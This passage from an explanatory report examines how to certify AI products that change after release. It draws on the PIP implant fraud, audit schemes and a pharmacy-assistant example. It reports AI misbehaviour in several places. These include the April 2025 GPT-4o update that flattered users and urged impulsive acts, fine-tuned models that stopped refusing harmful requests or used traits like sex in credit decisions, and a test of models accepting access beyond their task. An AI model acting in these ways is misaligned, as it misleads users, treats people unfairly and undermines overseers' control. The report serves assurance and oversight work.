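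The Cour de cassation partly overturned this in May 2023. It agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. But the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for certification from April 2001, before the fraud started. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, French judges again held in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable.

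### What carries over to AI

Of the problems in Gujarat, the conflict of interest applies most directly to AI, because AI companies also choose and pay most of their assessors. When the Commission, rather than the provider, assigns the notified body, the EU comes close to one part of the Gujarat reform. New York City could go further by charging employers a fixed fee, assigning the auditors and having a second firm recalculate the results of one audit in five. These checks would cost much less than Gujarat's, because the second firm could recalculate impact ratios from the same records instead of measuring smoke again.

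Repeat checks are less suitable for a safety case than for chimney emissions. A chimney has a true level of particulates, but two careful reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a developer's evidence is sufficient. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to guess the other's opinion. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and frontier AI has far fewer.

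The PIP case shows the danger of relying on management-system certificates alone. For many AI products, a certifier could easily make an unannounced check by opening an ordinary customer account, running its test CVs on the live tool, and comparing the results with those of the version it certified. It couldn't do this with a model that a developer uses only internally. For such a model, the closest equivalent of comparing gel with implants is the search for undeclared training runs at Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level.

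EU law now requires notified bodies to visit medical-device makers unannounced at least once every five years. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, says a planned reform would largely abolish these visits. In December 2026 TÜV-Verband also warned that exempting medical devices from parts of the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, but the PIP case makes the warning about unannounced visits somewhat more credible.

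Adverse selection is most likely with voluntary certificates, such as those for AI agents. A researcher could repeat Edelman's comparison by running the same attacks on certified and uncertified agents, although there are probably too few certified agents yet. Compulsory schemes avoid the problem only if companies can't opt out. Employers in New York City can opt out by keeping a bad audit private or by giving the hiring tool's score less weight.

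### What certification costs

Certification fees are mostly fixed, so they burden companies with few sales the most, as the AI Act's compliance costs do. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to the committees that write the standards. A rule that makes products safer may therefore leave buyers with fewer products to choose from.

Delays in certification can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a new version of the scan-reading software finds two more tumours per 10,000 scans, and hospitals use it for 50,000 scans a month. A three-month wait for approval would delay the diagnosis of about 30 patients. Stricter checks usually take longer. BBBOnLine's privacy seal required more evidence than TRUSTe's and had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman studied it, and later closed to new applicants.

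A certificate can also make people less careful. Suppose an uncertified CV tool wrongly rejects 4% of good applicants, and a recruiter who rereads the rejected CVs catches half of these errors, leaving 2%. The employer then buys a certified tool that wrongly rejects only 3%, and stops the rereading. Although the new tool is more accurate, the share of good applicants who are rejected rises from 2% to 3%. Economists have found that online merchants with a seal can charge higher prices without losing customers, so buyers evidently rely on such marks.

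### Could liability or incident reporting do the same work?

An alternative to certification is to make companies pay for the harm they cause and require them to report incidents. A company usually knows its product better than any outside assessor, and having to pay for accidents gives it a reason to look for faults that no checklist covers. Without certification, it can also release improvements without waiting for approval.

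Certification generally adds little when faults are frequent and visible, because customers will soon notice them. If an agent wrongly cancels one order in 10,000, a test of 3,000 orders has a 74% chance of missing the fault. But at a million orders a month, about 100 customers will have reason to complain each month, and the fault should soon be obvious.

Liability works only if victims know about the harm, can prove its cause, and can find somebody able to pay. Rejected job applicants often don't know that they have been harmed. Many women with PIP implants could not find anybody able to pay. PIP went into liquidation the same month that inspectors discovered the fraud. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that the company's insurance covered only harm in France and its overseas territories. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Urteil in der Rechtssache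 C-581/18* (2020) that patients could not use the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality to challenge this limit. The insurer therefore did not have to pay women treated in Germany, and courts rejected their claims against the certifier.

Liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company with €5 million in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage. The expected harm to others is €1 million a year, but the company can expect to lose at most €5,000. It would not spend €100,000 a year on a precaution that removed the danger, although this would prevent ten times that much expected harm. Incident reporting does not solve the problem, since the first report might be of the disaster. A compulsory check that the precaution is in place could help if somebody knows which precaution works. For loss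 of control of an advanced system, that is often uncertain, so certification, like liability, is weak against that risk.

Liability can still improve certification if it applies to the certifier. TRUSTe sold a seal of trust, but its terms told users not to rely on its certificates. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for their worst errors when they fail to take reasonable care. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues recommend for careful auditors need not cover an auditor who looks at a year's purchasing records and fails to notice that the main ingredient is missing.

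## Certifying a system that changes after release

PIP hid the change to its implants, but AI companies usually change their products openly, and often for good reasons, such as correcting a fault. Either way, the certificate describes a version that customers no longer get. Suppose a company sells pharmacies an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The company built the assistant on another company's language model. It updates the assistant every month, but a full assessment takes three months. Pharmacy customers ask the assistant ten million questions a day.

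### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change | Does the assistant's maker notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Further training on last year's conversations (fine-tuning) | The maker | Yes |
| Instructions or filters | A new rule to keep answers under 100 words | The maker | Yes, but it may not count this as a new version |
| Tools or data sources | Access to customers' prescription records | The maker or a pharmacy | Usually |
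| The supplier's model | A different model behind the same name | The supplier | Perhaps not |
| Users or surroundings | A rush of questions about a new weight-loss drug | Nobody in particular | Perhaps not |

Even a new instruction that looks minor can need a test, because an assistant told to be brief may start leaving out a warning about alcohol.

An AI product's error rate can change without a software update, and so without a new version number, when customers start asking different questions. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 0.1% of questions about familiar medicines and 2% of questions about a new drug. If the new drug's share of all questions rises from 1% to 20%, the overall error rate rises from about 0.12% to 0.48%.

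Suppliers can also change a model without telling their customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how a supplier can alter a model's weights, safety rules or servers while customers' software keeps calling the same address. Some changes are accidental, as when a fault at Anthropic in 2025 sent up to 16% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that a model's behaviour can change greatly in two months. They tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface with 14 conversation openings about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, while another AI model played the user for 20 turns. In mid-August 2025, an existing benchmark had recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing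 with the user. In early October, the ratio was roughly the reverse, although the model's name was the same. The change was an improvement, but it meant the August results no longer described the model people were using.

That name ended in "latest", so customers could expect updates. A dated name offers more protection against unexpected changes but doesn't guarantee that there will be none. The experiment in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024. An effect that averaged 1.18 on the study's scale in May 2026 was zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers inferred a silent update, though this is one case and they could not see what the supplier had done. Even with fixed weights, a supplier can change the safety filters or the system that routes requests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias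 in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that, under the same name, began refusing two veterinary questions it had previously answered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, which reduced the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

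According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

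Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update on the strength of the good results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

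The user trial was a particularly weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged the result by users' reactions. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in such a trial whether or not its advice was good.

An outside certifier would probably have passed the update too, because its requirements would not have covered flattery. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring the model in use and limited the harm by reversing the update within days. A rule requiring a new assessment before every change would have kept the flattering version in service longer. Any such rule should therefore let a company return at once to a version that has already passed.

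OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an optional early trial. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but they are a company's promises about its own procedure.

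The way people used ChatGPT had also changed, along with the model's weights. They sought deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, a use OpenAI says it had not made a priority. Flattery that is only a nuisance when a user shares a poem is dangerous when the user plans to stop taking medication. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so an assessor that took three months over each would have fallen further behind with every update.

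### Newer models and specialised models

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews research on how language models change after release, much of which goes back to two 2023 studies. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. More recent studies have measured both effects in more detail.

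A newer model is not necessarily safer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of models from four companies with 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and collected 82,256 human ratings. GPT-4o produced harmful content for 4.3% of the text prompts and GPT-5 for 26.2%. The rate for Claude Sonnet rose from under 3% in version 3.5 to about 20% in version 4.5. The rate for Mistral's Pixtral models fell from 63% to 60% on text and from 72% to 50% on prompts with images.

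Stricter rating by the second group of raters may explain part of the increase, but it would also have raised Mistral's figures. The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests outright, which probably contributed. The increases in the paper's summary (8% for GPT and 10% for Claude) are much smaller than these rates imply, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Companies have since replaced all eight models, but the pharmacy assistant's maker should still test a newer model before switching to it.

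Fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal drugs.

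The second example, a model for credit decisions, is more worrying for a certifier. After fine-tuning, its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusals of harmful requests overall fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that asked it to discriminate between borrowers, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The discrimination percentages fit a set of just 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell only from two to none, but answers citing such traits rose from 16 to 23. A maker that checked only quality and general safety would probably have approved this model.

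Repairs also need testing. The best method Seth and colleagues tried raised the clinical model's refusal rate to 72.0% in under five seconds without lowering its exam score. When they applied a repair too strongly, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

Other studies of medical fine-tuning give mixed results. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one medical model was safer than the general model it came from, while three others were less safe. An assessor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe.

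A test can also miss a change because of one setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked it 180 questions about whether it would turn down extra resources or access that its task didn't need. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model with reasoning on did about as well as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it did 30 percentage points worse.

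Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money. If the pharmacy assistant's maker did this, a fault that had been in the weights since the last assessment could appear in the answers. The experiment used small models and deliberately bad data, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary products, but testing with reasoning both on and off costs little.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest change each test could reliably detect. With reasoning on, it was about 3 percentage points for these questions. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, so it was at least 6.5 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A finding of no change means little unless the tester also reports the smallest change the test could detect.

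### The arithmetic of retesting

If the pharmacy assistant's maker runs 3,000 test questions every month without finding an error, then by the 3/n rule, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At ten million questions a day, that is up to 10,000 wrong answers daily. To lower the limit to 100 a day, the maker would need 300,000 error-free answers for every version. If a pharmacist took a minute to mark each answer, this would take 5,000 hours, or about 33 full-time pharmacists for a month. Software can mark answers more cheaply, but it also makes errors.

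A single average can hide a fault that affects only some customers, so the maker might run separate checks on topics such as children's doses, pregnancy and alcohol. If it runs 100 independent checks after each update, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Staff would get an alarm after almost every update, even if nothing had got worse, and might learn to ignore the alarms.

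Making each check stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, would lower the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%, but each check would need about 2.4 times as many cases to detect a real change as reliably as before. Repeating only the checks that raised an alarm, using new questions, requires fewer cases. This lowers the chance of a false alarm remaining after the repeat to about 22%, but it also makes a real fault easier to miss. A check that detects a given fault 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

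### Five ways to handle a monthly update

If every update needs a full assessment before release, each version will reach customers three months late. The assessor could work on three versions at once to keep releases monthly, but the maker would have to pay for twelve full assessments a year. Corrections would also be delayed, so a fault that causes 10,000 wrong answers a day would produce about 900,000 of them while the assessor examined the fix.

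Most schemes require a new assessment only after a major change, such as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act, and usually let the maker decide what counts as major. A product can then get steadily worse over twelve small updates without any one of them looking important.

Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), suits monthly updates much better. If the tests in the plan take a week, the maker can keep to its schedule. But the plan works only for changes that somebody foresaw and harms they know how to test for. A plan for GPT-4o could have included training on users' ratings, and the April update might well have passed every test in it.

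A certificate for the organisation would stay valid through all twelve updates, because it does not cover any particular version. Auditors can check whether staff followed the release procedure, but OpenAI released a bad update despite having a procedure with several stages and expert testers. An auditor of the pharmacy assistant's maker should therefore also ask how quickly the company could detect and withdraw a bad version.

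Regular retesting has an advantage over retesting only after a major change because it does not depend on anyone noticing the change. A test every three months, as in the AIUC-1 scheme for AI agents, would eventually reveal a supplier's unannounced update. But if the February update introduces a fault and the next test is in April, the assistant could give about 600,000 wrong answers before then.

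Monitoring in use is the only one of the five that follows customers' questions as they change. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 random answers a day. If an update introduces a fault in 0.1% of answers, they have a 95% chance of seeing an example within three days, but by then the assistant will have given 30,000 wrong answers. If the maker releases the update to 1% of customers first and checks 1,000 of their answers a day, it has the same chance of seeing an example in that time, after only 300 wrong answers. Gradual release is very valuable for a product this widely used, but it still depends on reviewers recognising the fault. OpenAI's small user trial failed because nobody was measuring flattery.

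The pharmacy assistant would probably need a combination of these methods. Its maker could agree with an assessor on a plan for monthly updates, release each update gradually, and have the product fully assessed once a year and before any change of underlying model. The annual assessment would be out of date by the time it finished, but the assessor might notice a harm that the monthly tests do not cover. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a similar mix of scheduled reviews, monitoring, planned attempts to defeat safeguards, and reassessment after particular events. Its schedules are only illustrations, and nobody has yet tested whether the monitoring improves results.

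*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests researching a similar approach for products that keep learning, in which monitoring leads to periodic reassessment instead of a new certification. Standards for assessors would also have to cover statistical methods for detecting when a product has changed in use.

### Certificates tied to a version

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, the safety settings, how people access the product, and which changes would require a new evaluation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for agents, with faster renewal after minor updates. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate that certifiers could suspend as soon as a product went beyond what they had approved. Insurers, regulators and customers would all see the same status.

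This would fix a weakness, because buyers often can't tell whether a product is still the one the assessor examined. The software identifier under UN Regulation 156 already helps inspectors check this for cars. The certificate also has to state how people reach the product. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface, although OpenAI presented the two as versions of the same model.

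Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as routers and operating systems, apply only to an exact version. Patel (2026), drawing on experience at a testing laboratory, explains in *SoK* that these evaluations often take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the vendor then issues a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version or stay certified with a known weakness. Some procedures extend a certificate to minor updates, but attackers move faster than these procedures allow. A pharmacy whose contract required the certified version of the assistant might similarly have to keep a version with a known error about doses.

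Patel suggests two alternatives for software that changes constantly, though neither is ready for use. A certifier could assess the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them, or it could certify a small core that rarely changes and let the rest change. In the pharmacy assistant, this core might be a simple program that compares every dose with a fixed table and blocks any that are too high. The certificate would remain valid when the maker replaced the language model. It would cover only doses, but buyers could rely on it much more than on an old certificate for the whole product.

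Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is also no agreement on how big a change should be before a certificate lapses. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests checking how a system's parts depend on one another. If a changed part still does what the other parts rely on, the assessor needs to recheck only that part. This would work well for a change to the pharmacies' opening hours. But a new language model affects nearly every answer, so the assessor would have to repeat most of the tests.

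### Automating the reassessment

Software can run most of these tests overnight. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of questions and a new set, and measuring how often the new version chooses a different kind of response from the old one, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. If the old and new versions of a pharmacy assistant differ in kind of response on 45 of 3,000 questions, the measure is 1.5%, and a pharmacist can examine those 45 cases. The measure would miss a change from a correct dose to a wrong one, because both versions gave an answer, so the maker must separately test whether the answers are right.

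Testing would cost even less if the assistant's maker could predict which answers an update had made worse and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that works universally for this. One signal worked fairly well on a coding test for one update of the Qwen models but was much weaker for the next. The maker would therefore have to keep testing questions that nobody expected the update to affect.

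Chishti and colleagues propose automatic gates for model updates. The company that uses a model writes down what its product requires, groups the tests by risk, and holds back an update if it scores too low in any group. They tested this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from one model to the next, but the models often failed tasks that required strictly formatted data. This supports scoring each group separately, but the trial is far too small to show where to set the passing scores.

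A gate can't block an update that the supplier has already made to the model under the same name. The assistant's maker could then only switch to another model or turn the assistant off.

Automated tests also need something to mark the answers, usually another AI model. Kaplan argues that a marker's errors matter less when comparing two versions, because the same errors affect both scores and largely cancel out. That holds only if the marker stays the same. In the experiment whose effect vanished between May and June 2026, the apparent change came from the marker, GPT-4o. A certifier should use a marker it can download and keep unchanged, as Kaplan did.

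Automatic suspension seems the riskiest part of these proposals. With 100 checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the pharmacy assistant would lose its certificate after nearly every update, even if nothing had got worse. An alarm should normally lead to human review. Immediate suspension makes sense for a few clear failures, such as a dose check that has stopped running.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a safety case up to date by comparing each new version with the previous one, using dated evidence for both. The comparison should also include the originally approved version, as in an FDA change plan.

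### Who would pay

When a supplier updates a language model, every company that builds on it can be left with testing to do. If 2,000 companies use the model and each spends 50 hours marking 3,000 answers after an update, they spend 100,000 hours in total. Chishti and colleagues' framework leaves this testing to the companies that use the model, because suppliers rarely disclose enough for anyone else to do it. They list the cost of continuous testing among the unsolved problems.

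A supplier could reduce the total considerably by announcing each change, publishing its own test results and keeping the old version available for at least three months. The pharmacy assistant's maker could then finish its assessment before switching. The supplier would have to run two models at once and would probably pass on some of the cost, but this still looks cheaper than having thousands of customers search for changes they weren't told about. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

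Like certification fees, monthly retesting burdens small organisations most. At 50 hours a month, it would take up about a third of a full-time employee's hours. A hospital that built a similar assistant for its own patients might stop updating it or stop testing it.

Monitoring finds a fault only after a customer has received a wrong answer, and gradual release concentrates that risk on the people who get the new version first. The maker could ask for volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do for its early trials. Volunteers may be younger or more confident with technology than the average pharmacy customer, so the maker would still need to monitor the update closely when everyone else got it.
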